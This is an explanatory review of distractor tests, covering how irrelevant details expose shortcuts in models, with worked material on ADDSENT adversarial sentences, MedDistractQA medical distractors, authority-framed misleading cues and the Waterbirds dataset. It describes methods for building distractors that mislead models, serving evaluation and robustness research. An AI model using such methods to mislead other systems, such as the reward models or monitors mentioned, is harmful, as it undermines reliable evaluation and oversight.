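# Distractor sensitivity: what irrelevant details reveal about the features AI models rely on

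## What a distractor test measures and what it can show

A distractor test checks which parts of an input a machine-learning model responds to. The tester adds a detail that doesn't change the correct answer, then sees whether the model's answer changes. Researchers have run such tests on systems for reading comprehension, image recognition and school mathematics, and more recently on models that developers use to train and supervise other models.

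If a language model changes its diagnosis when "he" becomes "she" in a patient's history, and the patient's sex has no bearing on the case, that change alone doesn't show that the model diagnoses by gender. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 vignettes from a medical exam dataset, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of them. When they left gender alone and reworded one sentence in each vignette, the model changed its answer on 14.1%, a statistically indistinguishable rate.

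### Features, reliance and shortcuts

A *feature* is any property of an input that a decision rule could use, such as the presence of a word, the length of a text, the shape of an object, or whether two sentences contradict each other. A feature is *task-relevant* if the correct output depends on it. A *distractor* is a detail added to an input that does not change the correct output. Swapping one irrelevant detail for another ("he" for "she") also leaves the correct output unchanged. *Distractor sensitivity* is how much a model's outputs change when testers add distractors. A *prediction flip* is a change in the answer to a single example, in either direction.

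A model *relies* on a feature if changing that feature alone changes its output. A model can represent a feature without relying on it, and probes, a popular tool for looking inside models, detect only representation. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict the feature from the model's activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an output). *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives a simple example of how a probe can mislead. A network takes three whole numbers, i, j and k, and computes three internal values: i + j, i + j + k, and k. The output weights are 0, 1 and 0, so only i + j + k reaches the output. A probe recovers i + j perfectly from the first internal value, but changing that value would not affect the output.

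Networks that learn from data behave this way too. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They used only sentence pairs with past-tense main verbs, so tense could not help with the task. Probes still recovered tense with about 80% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Much of that accuracy came from the pretrained word vectors the models started with, since it fell to between 60% and 63% in a companion experiment with random starting vectors.

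Showing that a model relies on a feature requires an intervention. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removes a property from a model's representation and measures the effect on the main task. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues did something similar in *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), using Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and a probe for truth. They split the activations into thousands of components and deleted small sets of them. Deleting components that mattered to both the probe and the model's answer flipped 13% to 27% of its true/false answers, depending on how many they deleted. Deleting components that mattered mainly to the probe flipped 6%, and deleting random ones flipped 1%. A distractor test can also provide evidence about reliance because it intervenes on the model's input.

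A *spurious correlation* is an association between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but is not part of the task. *UNMASK* (2026) gives an example from natural language inference. Sentence pairs with a word like "always" in one sentence and a word like "never" in the other tend to be labeled "contradiction", with an odds ratio of about 10. Sentences can contradict each other without these words, as *UNMASK* shows by rewriting a pair about temples in Nepal to remove the extreme words and negations while keeping the contradiction.

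A *shortcut* is a decision rule that works on familiar data by using a spurious correlation and fails when the correlation breaks. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, while the moons were smaller and always at the top left or bottom right. Rules based on shape, the number of white pixels, or location would therefore all fit the data. The network learned to use location, and it did no better than guessing once the researchers broke the link between location and shape. More test pictures of the original kind would not have exposed this, because all three rules classify them correctly.

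Shortcuts are a particular worry in models that judge other models:

- A reward model scores a language model's responses, and developers use the scores to train that language model. According to Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, most learn from pairs of responses, with training that raises the score of the one people preferred relative to the one they rejected.
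- A safety classifier, or guard, labels prompts or responses as harmful or harmless. Developers use the label to decide what a chatbot may answer or show.
- A monitor watches another model's text, actions or internal activations for signs of trouble. It may be a second language model reading a transcript, or a probe reading activations.

### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, wrote down what a model would have to do to pass every test of this kind. Let X be the input and Z some factor that should not influence the prediction, such as the cuisine in a restaurant review. Write X(z) for the input as it would have been had Z taken the value z, with everything else left alone. Call the model's prediction rule f. It has *counterfactual invariance* with respect to Z when

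f(X(z)) = f(X(z′))

for all values z and z′ that Z can take (the full definition allows exceptions of probability zero). In words: change the irrelevant factor in any way, hold the rest fixed, and the prediction stays put. If "tasty Mexican food" becomes "tasty Indian food", the predicted sentiment should not move. For a distractor, Z covers the absence of the detail and every form in which it could appear.

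An ordinary dataset cannot show whether a model meets this condition, because it contains each review with only one cuisine. In a distractor test, the tester writes the missing version with the other cuisine, though only for the few values of Z they think to try.

The equation does not determine what Z should be, so the analyst has to decide. Veitch and colleagues informally call a correlation spurious when a model depends on something that an analyst thinks should not matter. Using a film's genre to predict a reviewer's opinion may be reasonable in one application and not in another. (What invariance implies for accuracy on new data also depends on whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text.) Demir and colleagues built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender, and had to judge for each pair whether the difference affects what a correct response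 requires. They labelled the pairs under a policy they developed with domain experts. They point out that invariance is not always desirable, because some tasks call for treating groups differently.

The equation also needs loosening for chatbots, which sample their text and may word the same advice differently each time. Demir and colleagues ask instead that each task-relevant behaviour h be about equally likely under the two versions of the prompt, x and x′:

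p(H(Y) = h | x) ≈ p(H(Y) = h | x′)

Y is the response, and H(Y) is its substance: conclusions, recommendations, assumptions, supporting information and tone. There is no general way to compute H, so the training method compares reward-model scores instead, though the reward model may have its own sensitivities.

### From a changed output to a claim about features

Suppose the output did change. Concluding that the model relies on the wrong feature takes four premises:

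1. The detail is irrelevant, so the correct output is the same with it and without it.
2. The change exceeds the *noise floor*, the amount of change that repeated sampling produces with no distractor at all.
3. The change exceeds what a *matched control* produces, meaning a neutral insertion of similar length and position.
4. The change follows the content of the detail.

It is often hard to ensure that a distractor is irrelevant. A patient's sex makes no difference to many medical complaints but is decisive for others, so Yang and colleagues used vignettes without sex-specific conditions, such as ovarian or prostate cancer, in their triage experiments. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added distractors to eleven datasets, checked whether any of them happened to help with the problem, and removed 2.7% of their data.

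The noise floor exists because language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) collected 20 answers to each question with nothing added, and another 20 with irrelevant text added, spread over ten passages. To estimate the floor, they drew mock groups of answers from the unaltered runs alone, treated some as if they had come with added text, and computed the apparent effect. They then subtracted this floor from the real measurement. The floor is above zero because their measure averages the size of each question's change regardless of sign, so random gains and losses add up instead of cancelling out. Overall accuracy, by contrast, can hide changes because it can stay flat while many answers flip, some to right and some to wrong.

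An effect above the noise floor shows that an edit changed the model's answers, but not which part of the edit changed them. Changing "male" to "female" also changes the tokens (the word fragments a language model reads) and the statistics of the text around them. Yang and colleagues therefore compare each edit with a paraphrase that alters nearly the same share of tokens. The share matters because a larger paraphrase can flip more answers. On one triage question, rewording 5% of the tokens flipped 6% of a small Llama model's answers, and rewording 60% flipped 14%. They also checked 24 combinations of edit, question and model against plain resampling. In 14 of them the edit had an effect beyond sampling noise, but in 12 of those 14 the effect disappeared when they compared the edit with the paraphrase instead.

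Paraphrase is an imperfect control because rewording a clinical vignette can change its meaning, which sets the threshold for detecting an effect too high. They therefore interpret a null result as "indistinguishable from paraphrasing" rather than as no effect. The test can still detect some effects. When they swapped the gender terms and asked the models whether the patient was male, 87% of the smaller model's answers flipped, as did 96% of the larger model's.

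*RuleArena* (2024) controls for prompt length. It gives models tax problems with extra forms that contain only zeros, and for comparison it lengthens the prompt with meaningless placeholder tokens. The zero-filled forms hurt performance significantly and the placeholders only slightly, so length alone cannot explain the drop.

A content effect should have a direction as well as a size. *Beyond Answer Changes* (2026) tests models that answer questions about sound recordings. Sham edits, which check whether the editing process itself affects answers, changed fewer than 1% of answers, and edits to background stretches changed fewer than 1.6%. Replacing the sound a question was about with another of the same class left accuracy within 5.2 percentage points of the original, while replacing it with a sound of a different class often led the models to name the new sound. This result counts in the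 models' favor because the sound is relevant to the task. If answers shifted in the same way toward what a distractor's content suggested, that would be evidence that the models rely on an irrelevant feature.

### Four explanations of a changed output

A changed output may result from sampling noise, a general effect of adding any text, a learned shortcut, or a reasonable reading of the detail as relevant. Several of these causes can contribute to the same set of results.

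Sampling noise is the easiest explanation to check. If answers change just as often when the tester reruns the same prompt unchanged, noise is enough to explain the changes, and the apparent effect should shrink as the tester averages over more runs.

A general effect of added text would show itself in a neutral insertion that does about as much damage as the distractor. Models differ a good deal here. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, random documents lowered the average score of Gemini-2.5-Pro by 9.0%, and misleading passages generated from the question itself lowered it by 38.3%, so content did most of the harm. For the much smaller DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B the figures were 64.2% and 80.6%, which means that almost any text would do. (The two sorts of passage differ in more than their resemblance to the question, so the comparison is rougher than a matched control.)

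If a model relies on a learned shortcut, a distractor that triggers it should shift the model's answers in a particular direction. For example, if a model has learned to associate extreme words with contradiction, adding "never" in a harmless clause should shift its answers toward "contradiction" in particular, whatever the clause is about. It would be even stronger evidence if the sensitivity disappeared after retraining the model on data without the correlation, but outsiders can rarely do that with a commercial model.

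The remaining possibility is that the model reasonably treats the detail as relevant, because people who put a detail in a question normally mean something by it. The best-known evidence comes from psychology. Schwarz, Strack and colleagues (1987), in *Base-rates, representativeness, and the logic of conversation*, gave 44 college students a description of a man from a pool of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers and asked how likely he was to be an engineer. The description (four children, a careful temperament, a taste for sailing and mathematical puzzles) was of little diagnostic value. Students who believed that a psychologist had written it put the probability at 0.76 on average, while those who believed that a computer had drawn the same sentences at random from a file put it at 0.40. The base rate was 0.30, so the description had much less effect when nobody seemed to have chosen its details.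 When the researchers presented the task as a statistics problem, the order reversed, with 0.55 for a human author and 0.74 for the computer, though that difference was not statistically significant.

*Errors of judgment and the logic of conversation* (Schwarz, 2004) argues more generally that experiments present irrelevant information in a way that implies it is relevant, and so overstate how often people err. Psychologists dispute how much of the error this explains. *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* (Igou and Bless, 2005) found that useless details stopped weakening people's judgements of a product once the norms of conversation were in doubt. *Does the Dilution Effect Have a Conversational Basis?* (Kemmelmeier, 2007) reanalysed their data, added an experiment with 224 people and a meta-analysis, and concluded that the dilution effect occurs whether or not those norms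 apply.

If a model uses irrelevant details because it reasonably presumes they are relevant, its sensitivity to them should rise and fall with that presumption. *When Irrelevant Text Matters* (2026) partly supports this for models that answer questions about images. The same irrelevant text usually changed more answers when the prompt framed it as possibly related to the image. But performance generally fell under a neutral framing too, so a reasonable presumption of relevance explains at most part of the effect. *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (2023) instead weakens the presumption, with a prompt that tells the model to "feel free to ignore irrelevant information". This is a useful check, but it doesn't fully separate the two explanations, since the instruction might also suppress a shortcut. The result in *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) is similarly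 ambiguous. Text from an unrelated field disturbed models less than text from the same field. The models may have mistaken text from the same field for relevant material, but a shortcut based on shared vocabulary would explain the result equally well.

A matched control cannot separate a shortcut from a reasonable reading, because in both cases the model relies on the content of the detail. The fault lies in the model if it took a shortcut, but in the tester's wording of the question if the reading was reasonable.

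### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, a tester takes 100 questions that a model answered correctly the first time and asks them again under three conditions. The model gets 20 wrong with a distractor added, 12 wrong with a neutral sentence of the same length in the same place, and 8 wrong with nothing added.

With the distractor added, 20% of the originally correct answers became wrong. Resampling alone accounts for about 8 of those 20 percentage points, and adding any sentence at all accounts for another 4 (12 − 8). That leaves 8 points (20 − 12) for the content of the distractor. These rates do not identify *which* questions the content affected. Starting only from correct answers also hides any wrong answers that the distractor would have turned right.

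The estimate of 8 percentage points is also imprecise. Treating the conditions as independent samples gives a 95% interval of about −2 to 18, so a hundred questions are too few to rule out a content effect of zero. With a thousand questions and the same rates, the interval would be about 5 to 11.

Even then, the tester would not know whether the model was using a shortcut or reading the prompt reasonably, and would have to look at the wrong answers. If the distractor mentions a city and most of the extra wrong answers name that city, the change depends on what the distractor says. If the model keeps naming the city after the prompt explains that a computer picked the extra sentence at random, it is harder to argue that the model is reading the prompt reasonably.

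### What a passed test leaves open

Passing a distractor test is weaker evidence than failing one. A single change in the model's output that remains after all the controls refutes counterfactual invariance, but a pass can't establish it, because the definition covers every value of Z and a test tries only a few. A test can also miss other shortcuts. In the stars-and-moons problem of Geirhos and colleagues, randomising the size of the objects exposes a model that counts white pixels, but a model that relies on location still passes, as does one that relies on shape, the intended feature.

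A model can also pass a distractor test by ignoring too much. For example, a model that gives the same answer to every question is unaffected by any distractor. Failure to respond to a change in meaning is called *overstability*, and a distractor test cannot detect it. Detecting it requires a companion test in which the correct answer changes.

Sometimes the measure is too blunt to show how sensitive a model is. Zhang and colleagues note that a model that gets nearly everything wrong has few right answers to lose, so its low sensitivity may mean little. Counting changed answers can also miss a real bias. Yang and colleagues had the model Qwen3-32B decide from short biographies whether someone was a professor or a nurse. Swapping the gender changed only 0.7 percentage points more answers than paraphrasing did. Yet there was overwhelming statistical evidence that swapping a biography to female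 lowered the log-odds of "professor", a measure of how strongly the model favours that answer, by about half a unit. The model's preferences typically spread over 15 to 20 units on the same scale, so a shift of half a unit rarely changed its answer.

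## Added sentences that share words with the question

In 2017 the best reading-comprehension systems scored nearly as well as people on the standard test, but they might have done so largely by matching keywords. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) checked this by adding to each paragraph a sentence that looked like an answer to the question but wasn't one. Researchers have since run similar tests with medical exam questions.

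The standard test was SQuAD, a set of 107,785 questions that people wrote about Wikipedia paragraphs. The system has to find the stretch of words in the paragraph that answers each question. According to one paragraph, Peyton Manning was the oldest quarterback to play in a Super Bowl, at 39, and the previous record-holder was John Elway, who won Super Bowl XXXIII at 38. The question was which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. A neural network called BiDAF Ensemble correctly answered "John Elway". Jia and Liang then added this sentence to the end of the paragraph: "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." The network changed its answer to "Jeff Dean".

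### How ADDSENT writes a distractor

Jia and Liang's main procedure, ADDSENT, turns a question into a statement about something else in four steps. Their example is the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

1. A program changes the question's meaning. It replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms, and names and numbers with words that occur in similar contexts. "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign".
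2. The program picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one, from a list that covers 26 types. Here it picks "Central Park".
3. About 50 hand-written grammar rules combine the altered question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Five crowdworkers each correct the grammar, and three others throw out any version that is still ungrammatical or that conflicts with the right answer.

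This leaves up to five versions of the sentence. ADDSENT tries each one on the system and keeps whichever produces the worst answer. A milder variant, ADDONESENT, picks a version at random without testing any on the system.

The other two variants don't require the added text to be grammatical. ADDANY starts with ten random common words and repeatedly swaps them for other common words or words from the question, guided by how much each swap hurts the system's performance, which produces gibberish. ADDCOMMON runs the same search with only common words, so it doesn't deliberately add words from the question.

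### How much systems and people lost

Jia and Liang scored answers by F1, which gives partial credit. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the system's words that belong to the right answer) and recall (the share of the right answer's words that the system gave). If the right answer is "John Elway" and the system says "Elway", precision is 1, recall is 0.5, and F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.5 / (1 + 0.5), or about 0.67. Researchers usually average F1 over all the questions and multiply by 100.

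ADDSENT cut the average F1 of sixteen published systems from 75.4 to 36.4. Jia and Liang had used only four of those systems while developing it. Those four had an average F1 of 75.7 on the original paragraphs, 31.3 under ADDSENT, 46.1 under ADDCOMMON and 6.7 under ADDANY.

People lost much less than the systems did. A majority vote of three crowdworkers scored 92.6 on the original paragraphs and 79.5 under ADDSENT. Most of that drop comes from how ADDSENT selects its sentences. People make occasional mistakes on any paragraph, and ADDSENT keeps the worst result from up to five groups of people. If each group got 7% of questions wrong, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of five groups would get a given question wrong would be 1 − 0.93⁵, or about 30%. ADDONESENT avoids this problem because it uses one sentence and one group. People lost only 3.4 points on it, while the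 sixteen systems lost about 29 on average.

When a system's answer went from right to wrong under ADDSENT, the new answer came from the added sentence 96.6% of the time, compared with 27.3% for people.

These systems choose the most probable stretch of text and so give the same answer every time, which means sampling noise can't explain their lower scores. The added sentences were also nearly always irrelevant, as intended. Jia and Liang read 100 of the sentences that had fooled BiDAF Ensemble and found one that could count as an answer to the question, because the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic".

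### Overstability and oversensitivity

A better-known weakness of image classifiers is that noise too faint for a person to see can change their answers. Jia and Liang argue that the reading-comprehension systems they tested have the opposite problem, and compare the two roughly as follows.

| | Image classification | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|
| Change | Faint noise added to a picture | "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" becomes "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881" |
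| Does the meaning change? | No | Yes |
| The model's mistake | Treats the two as different | Treats the two as the same |
| Weakness | Oversensitivity | Overstability |

The Tesla sentence, unlike the Tadakatsu sentence, would answer the question "What city did Tesla move to in 1880?", but an overstable system accepts either. ADDSENT can expose this weakness, which an arbitrary irrelevant sentence would not, because it puts the change in meaning inside the distractor. A system that distinguished the Super Bowl from the "Champ Bowl" would have no reason to answer "Jeff Dean".

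### Which questions survived, and what retraining did

Of the questions that BiDAF Ensemble still got right under ADDSENT, 41.5% shared a run of four words with the original paragraph, compared with 21.0% of those it now got wrong. The model also did better on short questions. Questions of eight words or fewer made up 32.7% of its successes and 11.8% of its failures. Jia and Liang explain that ADDSENT always changes at least one word of the question, so the added sentence still shares plenty of words with a long question but may share almost none with a short one.

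One would expect both patterns if the system chose the sentence that best matches the question's wording. But they are only correlations, and short questions may also be easier for other reasons.

The ADDSENT sentences also transferred between systems, which suggests a common weakness. When Jia and Liang selected sentences against one of their four main systems and tested the other three on them, those three scored between 31.6 and 40.3, not much better than on sentences selected against them directly. ADDANY's gibberish transferred less well, apparently because the search had found quirks of individual networks. The systems it targeted scored between 2.7 and 11.7, but other systems mostly scored between 45 and 61 on the same words.

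Jia and Liang then retrained one system, BiDAF Single, with an ADDSENT-style sentence added to each training paragraph. They didn't use crowdworkers for this because it would have cost too much at that scale. They tested the retrained system on ADDSENT and on ADDSENTMOD, a modified version that puts the added sentence at the start of the paragraph and uses different fake answers, such as "Charles Babbage" instead of "Jeff Dean".

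| Training | F1 on original paragraphs | F1 on ADDSENT | F1 on ADDSENTMOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.8 | 34.8 | 34.3 |
| With added sentences | 75.1 | 70.4 | 39.2 |

The retrained system had apparently learned to skip the last sentence and to reject the usual fake answers. ADDSENTMOD changes both the position of the added sentence and the fake answers, so the experiment doesn't show how much each habit contributed. Someone who had tested only with ADDSENT would have concluded that retraining had nearly solved the problem.

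The system with ordinary training did equally badly on both versions, so its original failure did not depend on the sentence's position or the particular fake names.

ADDSENT has no control that adds a neutral sentence of similar length. Its distractors are extra sentences that both share words with the question and contain a candidate answer of the right type. To isolate word overlap, a tester would need a sentence with a fake answer but none of the question's words. ADDCOMMON comes closest, and its success shows that distractors can cause these systems to fail without borrowing words from the question. But ADDCOMMON searches for harmful words, so it isn't a neutral control either. The results make it likely that the systems relied partly on word overlap, but don't show how much.

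*Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?* (2021) later studied where the shortcut comes from, using two synthetic datasets that mark which questions a shortcut can solve. Models learned those questions earlier than the harder ones, and a high proportion of them in the training data hindered models from learning anything more sophisticated. *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (2022) measured reliance on word overlap more directly, using pairs of texts that share most of their words. The overlap suggests the right label in half the pairs and the wrong one in the other half. For example, if the task were to spot paraphrases, overlap would suggest the wrong label for "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog". The gap in accuracy between the halves measures the reliance, which decreased with larger models and longer training.

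*Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024) tested GPT-4 on questions that require combining several facts. Adding four fake paragraphs that laid out an alternative chain of reasoning still lowered the model's F1 from 91.1 to 77.0. This drop isn't comparable with the 2017 figures, because four coherent paragraphs are a much stronger distraction than a sentence about the Champ Bowl.

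### Clinical words in medical exam questions

A multiple-choice exam shows the model the wrong answers, so a distractor can point to one of them. *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?* (2022) defines the corresponding shortcut as choosing the option with the largest share of its words in the passage and question.

Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are easily distracted*, built a test called MedDistractQA that could trigger such a shortcut. They started from MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. For each question they took a medical term from a wrong option and had GPT-4o write a clinically irrelevant sentence around it. There are two kinds:

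- *Nonliteral* sentences use the term in a non-clinical sense, as in "The patient's zodiac sign is Cancer."
- *Bystander* sentences give the condition to someone else, possibly a pet. In one, the patient's aunt has a fish that had a heart attack.

One question describes a six-year-old boy with a urinary infection and asks what kind of virus is responsible. In the added sentence, the boy jokingly compares a novel's plot twists to single-stranded DNA. GPT-4o called this a "direct clue" and chose the single-stranded DNA virus, even though it noted that the virus it had in mind doesn't typically cause urinary infections.

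Across 29 models, adding nonliteral sentences lowered accuracy by 2.2 to 17.8 percentage points, and adding bystander sentences lowered it by 1.3 to 17.9. Proprietary models lost just under 4 points on average with either kind, and general open-source models lost nearly 11.

The same group ran a similar test in *Evaluating the performance and fragility of large language models on the self-assessment* (Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues, 2025), giving 28 models 2,904 text-only questions that neurosurgery residents use to prepare for their written board exam. They used only the nonliteral kind of distractor. Proprietary models lost between 1.4 and 6.7 points, and general open-source models lost between 5.6 and 20.4. Six models passed the exam without distractors, and one of those failed with them.

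### Medical training and stronger models

In MedDistractQA, extra medical training made no significant difference overall to how well models handled irrelevant sentences. The medical models lost 10.0 points with nonliteral sentences and 9.0 with bystander ones, but only three were tested, too few to rule out a moderate benefit. Two of them, Meerkat and UltraMedical, were versions of the same Llama model. Meerkat was significantly more robust than the original Llama, while UltraMedical was, if anything, slightly less so.

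The models' general strength mattered more. Their accuracy on the unaltered questions accounted for 58% of the variation in how much accuracy they lost with nonliteral sentences, and 49% with bystander sentences. The neurosurgery study found a similar relationship.

Stronger models may be better at recognizing irrelevant remarks, or they may be harder to sway because they have learned more medicine. *EXCISE* (Hong, Son and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for the second possibility. The researchers took questions that two 8-billion-parameter models answered correctly without a distractor and sorted them by how strongly the model favored the right option over the one the distractor would promote. In the quarter with the weakest preference, 57% to 78% of answers flipped to the promoted option, compared with 10% to 25% in the quarter with the strongest. A model that has learned less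 medicine will be nearly undecided more often, so a stray remark will have more chances to change its answer.

Hong and colleagues tested nine open models on MedDistractQA, and all of them lost 7 to 13 points. They also wrote a harder set of distractors, choosing for each question the sentence that most favored a wrong option according to another model, GPT-OSS-120B. The nine models lost 19 to 32 points on this set, and the two medical models among them lost about 20. Two doctoral students in geriatric epidemiology reviewed 100 of the harder questions and agreed that none of the added sentences changed the correct answer.

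None of the nine models is proprietary. The closest evidence from 2026 on proprietary models concerns chest X-rays. In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026) asked models whether an X-ray case was normal, after adding up to five unrelated earlier reports, such as ones on a knee X-ray or a brain scan. With five reports, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 86% to 84%, Gemini 3 Pro's from 86% to 85%, and that of the open model LLaVA 1.5 from 79% to 66%. Medical training again gave no consistent protection, since MedGemma lost 4 points and its successor, MedGemma 1.5, lost 14. The reports were not written to suggest a particular wrong answer, so GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro might do worse on distractors like those in MedDistractQA.

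### Whether the models match words, follow associations or take a hint

Vishwanath and colleagues ran most of their models at temperature zero, which removes nearly all the randomness from word choice, so sampling noise probably explains little of the loss. It is harder to rule out a general effect of adding text, because their main comparison has no neutral sentence. In a supplementary experiment, they put the same distracting sentence into every question, but those sentences also contained clinical terms. They don't report giving the altered questions to physicians, so there is no human baseline like the one Jia and Liang collected.

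Hong and colleagues supply some of the missing controls. They wrote sentences of the same kind that point to the *correct* option. If added text merely disrupted the models, these sentences should have lowered accuracy as well. Instead they raised it. Averaged over four models, accuracy was about 65% on the plain questions, 40.8% with a sentence pointing to a wrong option and 78.5% with one pointing to the right option. (The sizes of the two effects aren't comparable, since the researchers selected the misleading sentences for their strength and the helpful ones at random.)

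The study also added distractors borrowed from other questions, which shared no content word with the current question's options. It measured each sentence's influence by blocking the model's attention to that sentence, so that later computation could not use it. Blocking a borrowed sentence changed 10% to 14% of answers, only slightly more than the 8% to 10% for an ordinary sentence of the case. Blocking the question's own distractor changed 31% to 42%. The borrowed sentences had the same style and a similar length, so most of the question's own distractor's influence must come from its content. This isn't quite a matched control, because each question also contained its own distractor.

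All nine models scored 4 to 10 points lower when the distractor came at the end of the case, just before the question, than when it came at the beginning or middle.

These controls show that the models respond to the option a sentence suggests, but not whether they do so by matching words or by associating meanings. Most of the distractors could work either way. One MedDistractQA example hints at association. Given a sentence saying that an aunt's friend carries candy because of "low blood sugar levels", GPT-4o chose "Hypoglycemia", which means low blood sugar but shares no word with the sentence. A proper test would vary shared words and shared meaning separately. If the wrong option is "heart attack", one distractor could mention a fish with a myocardial infarction, which shares only the meaning, and another could mention a chess player whose attack strikes at the heart of the board, which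 shares only the words.

The models might also be interpreting the questions reasonably. GPT-4o, for example, explicitly treated the remark about the novel as a hint. If so, it should matter who is speaking. In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) found that the speaker had a strong effect when the added sentence asserted that a particular wrong option was correct. GPT-5.4 chose that option 71 percentage points more often than with nothing added when the sentence came from an authority, but only 4 points more often when it came from a patient. A model has some reason to consider a claim about the answer, even a false one, so this result may not carry over to remarks about zodiac signs. The study's design is still useful because it pairs each false sentence with a true one. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026),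 which tests GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 among others, includes a neutral filler for each misleading cue, so it is possible to calculate how often a model chooses the cue's target answer without the cue.

Other evidence is harder to explain as a reasonable reading of the question. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant information made no significant difference in MedDistractQA and changed accuracy by at most half a point on Hong and colleagues' harder distractors. In one of Hong and colleagues' examples, the patient's aunt mentions that her parrot has teardrop-shaped feathers, and one of the wrong options is "teardrop cells". Llama-3.1-8B's written reasoning described the parrot as a red herring but then used it as a clue, and the model chose teardrop cells.

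The models' internal activations show a similar split. Hong and colleagues compared the activations for each sentence, read alone, with those for the rest of the case. By this measure, the distractor was the worst-fitting sentence in 78% to 93% of the questions where it had turned a right answer wrong. The models represented the mismatch but didn't rely on it enough in their answers to reject the distractor.

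## Backgrounds and textures in image recognition

The reading-comprehension tests exposed failures in already-trained models. Image recognition is better suited to studying how training produces a shortcut, because researchers can choose the background behind every object and train a network on those pictures.

Backgrounds also cause errors in practice. In their 2020 review of shortcut learning, Geirhos and colleagues describe networks that recognize cows on grassland but not on a beach. They also describe a network that seemed to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to identify each scan's hospital, for example by a metal token in the image, and combined this with the hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions.

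### Birds on matching backgrounds

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds to study this problem. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The network has to decide whether the bird is a waterbird, such as a gull or a mallard, or a landbird. In the training set, 95% of the birds of each type appear on the matching background. *Understanding new tasks through the lens of training data via exponential tilting* (2022) gives the exact counts:

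| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

A rule based only on the background would classify 4,555 of these 4,795 pictures correctly, or 95%, but would misclassify every bird in the two minority groups. Sagawa and colleagues therefore report *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest of the model's accuracies on the four groups. They took ResNet-50, a standard network already trained to classify photos from ImageNet, a large collection, and trained it further on Waterbirds. Its average test accuracy was 97.3%, but its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%.

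Average accuracy can hide a model's errors on a small group because it weights each group by its share of the training set. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of that set, so a model that got all of them wrong would lose only 1.2 points of average accuracy.

Sampling noise can't explain the gap, since the classifier doesn't sample its answers. The pasting can't explain it either, because the majority groups also consist of pasted birds. Relying on the background isn't clearly unreasonable. In the training set, 85% of the birds on water are waterbirds, so the background is real evidence about a bird that is hard to make out, as long as new pictures come from the same source. Using it is a shortcut because the researchers want a classifier that still works when the backgrounds change.

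### How training produces the shortcut

Classifiers usually learn by reducing the cross-entropy loss. For one picture this is −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. The picture's pull on the network's score is proportional to 1 − p, so it fades as the network becomes confident and correct. Here is how that could play out on Waterbirds, with real group sizes and invented probabilities:

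1. At first the network gives both labels a probability of 50%. Every picture has a loss of 0.69 and a pull of 0.5.
2. The network learns to tell water from forest, which is easier than telling a gull from a crow, and gives 95% to the bird that matches the background. For the 4,555 majority pictures, the loss falls to 0.05 and the pull also falls to 0.05.
3. The 240 minority pictures now have a loss of 3.0 each, which makes up about three quarters of the total. The majority pictures also contain information about what the two types of bird look like, but they have little pull left.
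4. The network can reduce the remaining loss either by learning to recognize the birds or by memorizing 240 pictures. A large network is able to memorize them.

The results of Sagawa and colleagues fit this sequence. After one pass through the training set, the network's average test accuracy was already 93.8%, close to the accuracy the background rule would give, and its worst-group accuracy was 6.7%. After 300 passes, it classified every training picture correctly, including the exceptions, but still misclassified 40% of new pictures from the worst group. Sagawa and colleagues raised worst-group accuracy to 86.0% by combining early stopping with group DRO, a method that trains on whichever group currently has the highest loss. However, group DRO requires a group label for every training picture.

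Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, measured the fading directly, using online comments rather than birds. They tracked the size of each example's gradient, which determines how much the example changes the network during training. In an ordinary classifier, the gradient quickly vanished for comments that the spurious correlation helped to classify. For the minority of comments that it didn't help to classify, the gradient started high but also decayed.

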